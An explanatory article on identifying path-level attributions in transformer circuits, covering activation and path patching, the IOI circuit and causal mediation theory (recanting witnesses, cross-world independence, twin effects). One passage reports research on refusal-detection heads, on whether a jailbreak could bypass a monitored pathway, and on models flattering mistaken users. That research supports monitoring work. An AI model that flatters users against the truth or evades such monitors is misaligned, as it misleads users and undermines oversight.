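# When path-level attributions inside transformer circuits are well defined and identifiable

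## What is a path through a transformer, and what does attributing behaviour to one mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Findings often describe a route through the network, in which information about the prompt enters one part, passes through a second, and changes the next word through a third. Such a finding is a path-level attribution. It is a stronger claim than saying that all three parts play some role, so it needs stronger evidence.

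### The residual stream, attention heads and MLPs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds more vectors to that one, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers influence one another only by taking input from it ("reading") and adding vectors to it ("writing").

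Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the equations for layer l as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l and h′ₗ is the stream halfway through it. Substituting each layer into the next gives

hₗ = h₀ + Attn₁(h₀) + MLP₁(h′₁) + … + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

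so the stream at any depth is the original token vector h₀ plus everything that earlier components have added.

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. Each head moves information between token positions. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. For position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position up to t, divides by a constant, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then uses them to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the stream at position t. An earlier component can influence a later head through any of the three inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that these influences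 differ in kind, since a change to the queries or keys alters which positions the head takes information from ("attends to"), while a change to the values alters what information it moves.

An MLP handles each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry of its input separately. Any information the MLP uses from other positions must therefore have come through an attention head.

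The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input this is little more than multiplying by a single number. But that number depends on the whole stream, so changing one component's output slightly alters how later components read all the other components' outputs.

### From layers to paths

Because the residual stream is a sum, a component in layer 2 can affect one in layer 9 directly, without going through the components in between. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) therefore represents a transformer as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. The nodes are components, and an arrow, or edge, runs from each component to every later one that can take its output as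 input. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. The researcher can choose whole layers, heads, single neurons, or heads with separate query, key and value inputs as the nodes, and this choice determines which influences count as direct and which as mediated.

A network of two functions is enough to show the structure. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use

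G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

as their example. To draw it, put the input x on the left with two arrows leaving it. One goes into a box f0 and the other skips the box, and the two meet at a point that adds them. Two arrows leave that point in turn, one into a box f1 and one around it, and they meet at a second addition, which is the output. The arrows around the boxes are skip connections, and they play the part of the residual stream. Four paths run from left to right:

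1. x → output, around both boxes
2. x → f0 → output
3. x → f1 → output
4. x → f0 → f1 → output

Each path corresponds to one appearance of x in the formula. The last two paths share the term f1(f0(x) + x), which doesn't split into a separate part for each unless f1 is linear. If f1 squares its input, for example, the result contains the product 2·x·f0(x), which comes from both paths together. Elhage and colleagues obtained a separate term for every path in transformers without MLPs by holding the attention patterns constant, which makes the output a linear function of the input tokens. A full transformer's graph still contains the paths, but its output no longer has a separate term for each one.

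Each further box doubles the number of paths, since a path can go through it or around it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A path has 13 ways across each attention layer (12 heads and the skip connection) and two across each MLP. The model therefore has 26¹² paths, about 95 quadrillion, before distinguishing token positions. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in the same model. A program can test all of those edges but not all of the paths, so in practice researchers assemble path claims from a small number of well-chosen experiments.

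### Patching, and a task to try it on

The standard experiment is activation patching. We run the model on one prompt and save a component's output (its activation). We then run the model on a second prompt, overwrite that component's output with the saved one, and let everything downstream recompute as usual. The effect of the patch is the resulting change in the final prediction.

The best-studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model has to continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each prompt has a corrupted counterpart with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as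 "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so no name repeats and no single answer is right. The paper calls the distribution of these counterparts pABC.

They scored the model by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and it scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure because a component that raises both names equally doesn't change it, and because, layer normalisation aside, each addition to the stream contributes additively to the score. But if the corrupted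 prompt makes the model favour the wrong name, a patch that merely damages the model can lower that name's score and look like a recovery.

Patching can go in two directions. In noising, the researcher puts an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt. If the logit difference falls, the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. If the logit difference recovers, the clean activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two methods are not symmetric, and that either one detects only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping all three names exposes most of what the model uses for IOI. A corrupted prompt that changed only the second "John" to "Mary" would keep the same two names in the same places, so patching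 would trace a narrower part of the computation.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. To do this they introduced path patching, a form of patching that lets a change travel only along chosen routes. They found a circuit, a part of the graph that they hold responsible for the behaviour, containing 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. In the table, S stands for the repeated name (John), and 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

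| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S to the token just after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second S, attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by attending to the token after the first S, which the Previous Token heads have marked |
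| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second S and steer the Name Movers' queries away from S |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the Name Movers do, but lower their scores |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying if the Name Movers are out of action |

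When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average output on pABC prompts, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. That is a good score, but the account is incomplete. They left the MLPs alone, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They also searched for awkward cases and found groups of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more or less than the full model, by as much as 3.09 logits. Knocking out all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads, the Backup Name Movers, made up the loss. Disabling a part can therefore also change the structure that the experiment was meant to reveal.

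### Three claims that sound alike

"The model uses the S-Inhibition heads to pick the right name" could mean that these heads matter, that their connection to the Name Movers matters, or that a whole path through them matters. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs a different experiment to test it.

The claim that a component matters is the weakest of the three, and ordinary activation patching tests it. In the toy network, patching f0 changes paths 2 and 4 together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where this misleads, because patching one component at a time gives the same result for two different circuits. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or dampens it.

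A component can also matter to a behaviour without being specific to it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the IOI circuit again in the larger GPT-2 Medium, and found that 25 of its 32 most important heads also served a task about the colours of objects. They took this as an encouraging sign that models reuse general building blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five newer models on six tasks. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. These results suggest that a list of important components gives rather little information about how a model does one particular task.

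The second claim is that an edge matters, meaning that one component makes a difference through what a particular later component receives from it. Wang and colleagues tested such a claim by changing only what the S-Inhibition heads contribute to the Name Movers' queries. The Name Movers' attention shifted towards the first "John", and the logit difference fell. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show why a list of components cannot replace such a result. In the toy network, f0 and f1 may both be important even though f1 does not use f0's output. Expressing this requires saying that path 4 is unused while the other three are used, which no selection of nodes can do.

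In the toy network the edge from f0 to f1 lies only on path 4, so the edge claim and the path claim coincide. In a real transformer an edge lies on an enormous number of paths, so the third claim, that a whole path matters, is not equivalent to the second. In the IOI circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and a weaker one for the name itself. When they patched the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, altering the position information in those heads' output had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves, whereas altering only the name had less than 8 per cent. So the position signal comes through the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, and the name signal must reach the S-Inhibition heads mostly by some other route. Both signals then cross the same edges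 to the Name Movers, so a test of those edges alone would not have distinguished the two routes.

A path can therefore be unimportant even if every edge in it is important. A may matter to B, and B to C, while nothing from A reaches C, because what B passes to C came from somewhere else. To show that a path matters, an experiment has to send a change in the input along the entire path and keep it out of other paths.

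These distinctions matter in practice when the behaviour is refusal or deception, because people may rely on the stated route to monitor or edit a model. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, describe heads that detect harmful requests and later heads that produce refusals. They acknowledge that disabling the first group cannot by itself establish a direct pathway to the second, so they patched the detection heads' output between harmful and harmless prompts. Putting the harmless version into a harmful run closed 19.5 to 34.6 per cent of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution in five models, but only 0.7 per cent in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. This is good evidence that the detection heads influence the refusal heads in those five models, but the patch covers every route between the two groups at once, so it does not show which connection a developer should watch or whether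 a jailbreak could get past it. On deception, Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that largely the same heads rank highest when a model flatters a mistaken user and when it evaluates a false statement. Pandey grants that this overlap could be a coincidence of rankings, and therefore compared individual edges in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, where the effects matched closely across tasks. Tracing edges between heads took too much computation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, so Pandey measured only the heads' direct effects on the output. The evidence for shared connections therefore comes from the smaller models, and a monitor for Llama 3.3 that assumed the same connections would depend on something nobody has measured in that model.

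## What is a path-specific effect, and when can experiments recover it?

Statisticians faced the problem of sending a change along one route while keeping it out of the others long before researchers began patching transformers. For example, a drug may act on a disease both directly and through its side effects, and its maker may want to know how much of the benefit comes through each route. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, has a precise definition of an effect along a path and a theorem about when experiments can measure one.

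### Natural effects

Let Z be a treatment, Y an outcome, and M a mediator, which is a variable that Z affects and that affects Y. Y(z) is the value Y would have in a particular person if we set Z to z, and Y(z, m) is its value if we also set M to m. Nobody is both treated and untreated, so most of these quantities describe things that never happen, and statisticians call them counterfactuals. The total effect of changing the treatment from a reference value z* (say, no drug) to a new value z is Y(z) − Y(z*).

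The simplest way to isolate the direct effect is to fix the mediator M at some value m and change the treatment Z from z* to z, which gives Y(z, m) − Y(z*, m). Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this the controlled direct effect and points out that it has no indirect counterpart. Fixing M blocks the path through M, but the direct arrow from Z to Y has no variable on it to fix, so we cannot block the direct path in the same way.

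Pearl's answer was to hold variables at the values they would have had in another situation, instead of at values the experimenter picks. The natural direct effect, Y(z, M(z*)) − Y(z*), is how much the outcome changes, relative to no treatment, when the person gets the treatment but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without it. The natural indirect effect, Y(z*, M(z)) − Y(z*), is how much the outcome changes when the person goes untreated but the mediator takes the value it would have had with treatment.

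In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated. The drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because it compares no drug with the drug without aspirin. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a positive dose is not zero, since the drug then works. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural indirect effect is also zero. The drug still cures the patient, so direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. A manufacturer hoping to remove the headaches would want to know the natural direct effect, averaged over patients. People take different amounts of aspirin for reasons unrelated to the drug, and a study that gave everyone the same dose would measure the controlled direct effect instead.

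The names vary between authors. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined such effects in 1992, and Pearl's natural indirect effect is their *pure* indirect effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses "natural indirect effect" for Y(z) − Y(z, M(z*)), in which the treatment stays at its new value while the mediator changes. This differs from Pearl's version when treatment and mediator interact.

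### Blocking arrows instead of variables

With several mediators there are more than two routes, and a researcher may care about a particular one. Pearl extended the definition to this case, and *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) bases its theorem on the extended definition.

In a causal model, each variable is a function f of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and of background noise u. To isolate some paths, we choose the set g of arrows that make them up, which Avin and colleagues call the effect subgraph, and block the other arrows. A blocked arrow stays in the graph, but it carries the value its source would have had under z*. Each function f therefore becomes

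f_g(p, u) = f(p, q*, u)

where p stands for the values of the parents whose arrows belong to g, and q* for the values that the remaining parents would have had under z*. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the treatment in this modified model:

effect along g = Y_g(z) − Y_g(z*)

The last term equals Y(z*) in the original model, because every arrow carries a reference value when the treatment is at its reference value. The formula gives the natural direct effect if g contains only the direct arrow, and Pearl's natural indirect effect if g contains everything except that arrow.

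Pearl's own illustration has a longer path, Z → R → M → Y, in a graph that also contains the shortcuts Z → M and R → Y. Isolating the long path gives these equations, with the noise left out:

r = f_R(z)

m = f_M(r, z*)

y = f_Y(r*, m), where r* = f_R(z*)

We replace one input to f_M and one input to f_Y, because holding R or M constant would block the effect. R then has two values, r when passed to M and r* when passed to Y. Pearl noted that experiments could not identify this effect even in very well-behaved models, and left readers to work out which path effects experiments could identify.

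### The AZT example

Avin and colleagues answered that question four years later. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except headache affects survival directly. This gives four paths:

1. AZT → survival
2. AZT → pneumonia → survival
3. AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
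4. AZT → headache → painkillers → survival

Suppose we suspect that antibiotics and AZT interact badly. We might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT, and compare that effect with AZT's total effect. In the graph, this means blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival.

The difficulty is that pneumonia has to take two values in the same patient. We left path 2 open, so the patient must have whatever pneumonia AZT causes. On path 3, the antibiotics must be those the patient would have taken without AZT, and these depend on the pneumonia the patient would have had without AZT. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

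Now suppose we suspect the painkillers instead, and block the arrow from painkillers to survival. Headache affects survival only through painkillers, so it needs only one value, the one it would have had without AZT. The survival rate in this imagined situation is

Σₕ P(survival | do(AZT, headache = h)) · P(headache = h | do(no AZT))

where "do" marks something the experimenter sets. Each factor comes from an experiment that someone could in principle run. Suppose that among patients on AZT, 70 per cent survive if we induce a headache and 80 per cent if we prevent one, and that 10 per cent of patients without AZT get headaches. Then the answer is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 80, or 79 per cent. Subtracting the survival rate without AZT gives the path-specific effect.

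### The recanting witness theorem

A variable R other than the treatment Z is a recanting witness if there is an open path from Z to R and both an open and a blocked path from R to the outcome Y. Avin and colleagues proved that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect if a recanting witness exists.

Identifiability here assumes that a researcher can set any subset of the observable variables to any values and learn the exact joint distribution of the others. P* is the collection of all these distributions, including the one from setting no variables. A quantity is identifiable from P* if every model with the same graph and the same P* gives it the same value. When identification fails, therefore, neither larger samples nor a different choice of which variables to set can help. P* leaves out the background noise, which the researcher can neither observe nor control.

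Two rules for redrawing the blocks, neither of which changes the effect, make the condition easy to check:

- **R1.** If every arrow out of a variable is blocked, unblock them and block the arrows into it instead.
- **R2.** If every path from Z to Y through a blocked arrow already has another blocked arrow further upstream, unblock the downstream one.

R1 moves blocks towards the treatment, and R2 removes redundant ones. In the painkiller case, R1 moves the block from painkillers → survival to headache → painkillers, and finally to AZT → headache. In the antibiotics case, it moves the block to pneumonia → antibiotics and then gets stuck, because pneumonia's other outgoing arrow is still open. In general, the rules push every block onto an arrow that leaves the treatment unless there is a recanting witness, in which case at least one block gets stuck partway.

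Avin and colleagues also proved the converse for Markovian models, in which each noise term enters only one function, so no two variables share a hidden cause. In these models, experiments identify the effect if there is no recanting witness. Once all the blocks are on arrows leaving the treatment, each variable needs only one set of inputs. Because different variables have independent noise, the probability of the whole combination is a product of probabilities that experiments can measure, as in the painkiller formula.

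Their proofs cover variables with finitely many values, and they note that the impossibility result doesn't hold for linear models. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the change in treatment multiplied by all the coefficients on the path's arrows. Experiments can measure each coefficient, and it doesn't matter that R has two values, because the contributions add.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

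A small example shows why the theorem holds. Its graph has arrows Z → R, R → M, R → Y and M → Y, and every variable is 0 or 1. M copies R, and Y is 1 only when M and R are both 1. R also depends on a fair coin U. In one model, R = U. In the other, R = U xor Z, so R equals U when Z is 0 and the opposite of U when Z is 1.

Whether we set Z to 0 or 1, R is 1 half the time in both models. If we set R or M ourselves, the models behave alike because everything after R works the same way in each. Observational data don't distinguish them either, since R is a fair coin independent of Z in both. The two models therefore have the same P*.

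With Z = 0 as the reference, isolating the effect of Z along Z → R → Y requires passing the value R has under Z = 1 directly to Y, and the value R has under Z = 0 to M.

| Model | U | R if Z = 0 (goes through M) | R if Z = 1 (goes directly to Y) | Resulting Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R = U | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R = U xor Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R = U xor Z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

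The probability that Y = 1 is 1/2 in the first model and 0 in the second. With Z = 0 throughout, it is 1/2 in both. The average path-specific effect is therefore 0 if R = U and −1/2 if R = U xor Z, and we cannot determine which model is right from any amount of experimental data.

In the previous example, Z has no effect on R in the first model, but the mixed counterfactual can also differ between models when Z affects R in both. Avin and colleagues give such a pair, in which R depends on a noise variable with three equally likely values. In both of their models, R is 1 with probability 2/3 when Z is 0 and 1/3 when Z is 1, but changing Z alters R for everybody in one model and for only a third of the population in the other. M again copies R, and Y is 1 if M, R or an extra fair coin is 1. The probability that Y = 1 in the mixed counterfactual is then 1 in their first model and 5/6 in their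 second.

In both pairs of models, experiments reveal the distribution of R under each treatment, but the path effect also depends on how an individual's value of R under one treatment relates to the same individual's value under the other. Running one individual under both treatments with the noise unchanged would show this relationship. This is rarely possible with patients but routine with a neural network, so the theorem has different implications for transformers.

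### Cross-world independence

Even without a recanting witness, identification depends on an assumption that experiments on the variables in the graph cannot check. In the simplest case Z affects Y both directly and through M, with no other variables. The natural direct effect requires Y(z, M(z*)), and as Steen and Vansteelandt explain, its distribution is a sum of joint probabilities:

P(Y(z, M(z*)) = y) = Σₘ P(Y(z, m) = y and M(z*) = m)

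One experiment can give the distribution of Y(z, m) and another that of M(z*). Neither shows both values for the same person, because Y(z, m) requires setting the treatment to z and M(z*) requires setting it to z*. To multiply the two probabilities, we have to assume that Y(z, m) and M(z*) are independent (cross-world independence). This holds in models where every variable has its own independent noise, because M(z*) then varies between people only through M's noise and Y(z, m) only through Y's.

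The assumption can fail in ways the experiments can't detect. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, show this with an imagined pair of studies of ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness. In a randomised trial of the drug, a clinic offers patients a second medicine for a side effect that can damage their sight. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take ivermectin, and there is no clinic. Some people are more inclined than others to accept any treatment. This inclination affects who takes ivermectin only outside the trial, and it affects eyesight through the clinic only inside the trial.

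So the inclination doesn't distort the relation between ivermectin and eyesight in either setting. But suppose we ask how well people would see if they had access to the clinic and took ivermectin only if they would have chosen it outside the trial. The inclination now affects both whether they take ivermectin and how well they see, so cross-world independence fails. A researcher who recorded only trial membership, ivermectin and eyesight would get the wrong answer from the standard formula. Even an experiment that assigned all four combinations of trial membership and ivermectin would not reveal the error.

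Without cross-world independence, data still limit the possible answers, sometimes only weakly. Two events with probabilities p and q occur together with a probability between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q), and Robins and colleagues use this to bound the direct effect when M and Y are both binary. Suppose that half the population would have M = 1 without treatment, and that under treatment, setting M to either value would give Y = 1 in half the population, though not necessarily the same half. The average of Y(z, M(z*)) is then exactly one half under cross-world independence, but could be anything from 0 to 1 without it.

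Natural effects are also generally not identifiable when M and Y have a hidden common cause, because their noise is then no longer independent. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a generalisation by Ilya Shpitser that groups variables linked by hidden common causes into "districts". A district is recanting if the chosen paths and the excluded paths both enter it directly from the treatment, even at different variables. Measuring another variable sometimes solves the problem. If the treatment affects M only through a variable L, and L affects Y only through M, then L can replace M in the calculation.

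### Edge consistency

Steen and Vansteelandt's main example is a study of unemployed people in which researchers invited 1,249 to workshops on looking for work and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops (Z) may raise people's confidence in their own abilities (R), help them find a job (M), and reduce depression (Y). Confidence may also help people find jobs, so there are four paths from the workshops to depression. If confidence, job-finding and depression share no hidden causes, experiments can recover these effects:

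| Path | First arrow | Recoverable by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop → depression | Z → Y | Yes |
| Workshop → job → depression | Z → M | Yes |
| Workshop → confidence → depression | Z → R | No |
| Workshop → confidence → job → depression | Z → R | No |

A counterfactual is edge consistent if each arrow leaving the treatment carries only one treatment value. This holds exactly when no chosen path begins with the same arrow as an excluded path, and in that case there is no recanting witness. The two paths through confidence both begin with Z → R, so choosing one and excluding the other would require that arrow to carry both treatment values.

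For edge-consistent counterfactuals there is a general recipe, the edge g-formula. It multiplies the ordinary conditional probabilities of the variables, giving each arrow out of Z the value that its paths require. To change only the direct path from workshop to depression, for instance, we calculate

Σ P(y | m, r, Z = 1) · P(m | r, Z = 0) · P(r | Z = 0)

summing over the values of m and r. Here Z = 1 means an invitation to the workshops and Z = 0 the booklet.

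The familiar split into effects "through employment" and "not through employment" fails this test, because confidence lies on one path that goes through employment and one that does not. Adjusting for confidence does not help, because holding it constant blocks part of the effect we wanted to measure. But leaving it out biases the comparison, because confidence affects both employment and depression.

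### Asking a coarser question

The safest response is to group paths that share a first arrow. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, note that the combined effect of the two paths through the witness is identifiable, although their separate effects are not. In the workshop study, researchers could estimate how much of the benefit comes through confidence, whether or not it also passes through a job. The size of each part of the benefit still depends on the order in which they switch the paths.

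Researchers can also focus on the narrower paths that remain identifiable. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, study the path from treatment to mediator to outcome that avoids the witness, which corresponds to workshop → job → depression. The usual method requires measurements of the witness, but a witness such as confidence may be hard to measure. Wu and colleagues instead use two observed proxies that carry enough information about the witness. If the witness and proxies all take finitely many values, each proxy needs at least as many values as the witness. The proxies must also satisfy independence conditions. For instance, one of them can be connected to the mediator or the outcome only through the witness, the treatment and background characteristics. The method recovers the effect along the path that avoids the witness, but doesn't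 separate the two paths that run through it.

### Splitting the treatment

Natural effects are defined by giving the mediator the value it would have had under a different treatment. Robins and colleagues noticed that the examples Pearl used to explain these effects instead describe altering the treatment, such as by making a drug that no longer causes headaches. They suggest studying the altered treatment itself.

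Their example is a cigarette, which we can divide into nicotine and everything else. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other ingredients do not affect blood pressure. People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers and all the other effects of smoking. Their risk of a heart attack would be Y(z, M(z*)), with smoking as z and not smoking as z*. If nothing else distorts the relation between blood pressure and heart attacks, data from an ordinary trial of giving up smoking are enough to estimate it:

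Σₘ E[Y | smoker, M = m] · P(M = m | non-smoker)

Effects that can be obtained this way are called separable effects. Their advantage is that experiments can test them. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial can compare the prediction with the result, whereas no trial of ordinary smoking can produce the mixed counterfactual.

The same idea works for any edge-consistent set of paths. We imagine that the treatment has one component for each arrow leaving it. Setting each component separately amounts to intervening on the arrows. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) uses this construction in an algorithm for path effects within subgroups, such as patients of a given age. The algorithm finds a formula for the effect whenever one exists. The paper also shows that an effect can be identifiable for the whole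 population but not for a subgroup. Robins and colleagues warn that the components may be purely formal. For example, a drug that affects ten things may not have ten ingredients that each affect one of them.

Splitting the treatment also can't get around a recanting witness R, because the paths we want to separate share the single arrow from the treatment to R and divide only after R. Suppose nicotine and the other ingredients both affected R. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still measure a real effect, but R would have a value that neither ordinary smoking nor abstaining produces. The result would therefore not be an effect along any set of paths in the original graph.

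### Changing the quantity

The remaining option is to replace the effect with a similar one that experiments can identify. In 2023, the statistician Iván Díaz proposed doing this with "recanting twins". The original definition requires the same person's R under both treatments. The new one keeps one of these values and replaces the other with a twin, which is a random draw from R's distribution among people with the same background characteristics. Since the draw is independent of the person's own R, the calculation no longer depends on how the two values are related within one person.

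In the coin example, the outcome is now 1 only if two independent fair coins both come up 1, so its probability is 1/4 in both models. We can therefore identify this quantity, but it differs from both original answers, 1/2 and 0. The twin effect along Z → R → Y is zero in both models because changing Z leaves R a fair coin, but the original effect along that path was −1/2 in the model with R = U xor Z.

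Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, reach a similar result from a different starting point. They treat each arrow as a channel for information and send the new treatment value down the chosen path only. Everything along that path gets fresh noise with the same distribution as the original. Their effects remain identifiable when there is a recanting witness. They consider this an advantage because, under the usual definition, recording an additional variable can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable. But recording the variable also lets the researcher ask about a narrower path, which is a harder question. Wu and colleagues insist that the witness must take the same realised value in both places it appears, because independent draws discard what is particular to the individual. They are right if the aim is to say what a change would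 do to a given person along a given path, since fresh draws define a different effect.

According to Le and colleagues, twin effects are still zero whenever the path has no effect on anyone, and they have the same sign as the natural effects when the path pushes everyone's outcome in the same direction. Twin and natural effects are equal if the outcome is linear in the witness and the mediator, with no interaction between them. The twin effects of the four paths do not add up to the total, so the method includes a fifth term for the presence of a witness.

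Le and colleagues then simulated cases in which a path could help some people and harm others, trying 320 combinations of parameters in each scenario. In the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, twin and natural effects ranked the paths differently in 37.5 to 59.7 per cent of cases. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 56 per cent.) The two effects had opposite signs in 8.1 to 27.5 per cent of cases for the path through the witness alone, and in 18.4 to 36.7 per cent for the path through the witness and then the mediator. Rankings differed more often as the correlation between a person's two values of R, which no experiment can measure, became more negative. The size of the fifth term did not predict in which cases the two effects would disagree.

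Some of these disagreements were harmless. When both the witness and the outcome were binary, the signs often differed, but the effects usually differed by less than 0.05. For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues also derive bounds on the gap between a twin effect and the natural effect it replaces. Researchers can calculate these bounds from their data to check whether the twin effect is close enough for their purpose. A ranking of paths by twin effect is a sound basis for choosing which path to act on only if the bounds are narrow enough to preserve the order.

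## Which transformer paths can ordinary interventions isolate, and which not?

To apply the recanting witness theorem to a transformer, we take the prompt as the treatment, with the corrupted prompt x′ as its reference value and the clean prompt x as its new value. The outcome is the model's score, and the model's components are the variables in between. To select a set of paths, we send clean values along their edges and let every other edge carry what it would carry on the corrupted prompt.

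An ordinary intervention sets a component's output, so everything that takes input from that component (its readers) receives the same value. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these node interventions with edge interventions, which change what one reader receives and leave the others alone. A recanting witness is a component whose readers need different values. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) says the residual stream "guarantees this condition for every mediator by construction", because information can always bypass a component through the skip connection. This is nearly true, but the exceptions matter, and whether a witness exists also depends on how we draw the model.

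### The witness in the toy network

In the toy network G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x, f0 has two readers, f1 and the output. To isolate the path x → f0 → f1 → output, we need

f1(f0(x) + x′) + f0(x′) + x′

Here f0 must send its clean value to f1 and its corrupted value to the output, so it is a recanting witness. The redrawing rules R1 and R2 do not resolve this conflict. Two of the three blocked edges, x → f1 and x → output, already start at the input, but the block on f0 → output cannot move back because f0's other outgoing edge, f0 → f1, is open.

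Each of the four paths has one edge that no other path uses, so we can select any of the 16 combinations of paths by choosing edges. f0 is a recanting witness in the eight combinations that include exactly one of the two paths through it. Selecting only x → f1 → output avoids this problem because f0 keeps its corrupted value throughout.

This graph has the same shape as the workshop study, with f0 in the place of confidence and f1 in the place of a job. Le and colleagues divide up the total effect in such a graph by switching the four paths over one at a time, which takes five combinations of values from start to finish. Only the middle one is generally not identifiable. In the toy network it is

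f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x′) + x′

The effects of both paths through f0 depend on this value. It is the end point for one effect and the starting point for the other, so experiments can recover the two effects only together.

### From one attention layer to full blocks

The simplest case is a model with one attention layer and no MLPs. Each head takes the embedded prompt as its input and adds its result to the output. Elhage and colleagues write the logits of such a model as a sum of path terms, one for the direct path and one for each head. The direct path can only predict the next token from the current one (as in "Barack" followed by "Obama"). Every path has its own first edge, so we can exclude a path by blocking its edge from the input. The input feeds every path, but it is the treatment, which the theorem does not count as a witness, so there is no witness whichever paths we choose.

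This depends on starting the paths at the embedded prompt. If we drew the tokens and their embeddings as separate variables, every path would begin with the arrow from the tokens to the embeddings. The embedding would then be a recanting witness whenever we included some paths and excluded others, even though the model would be the same.

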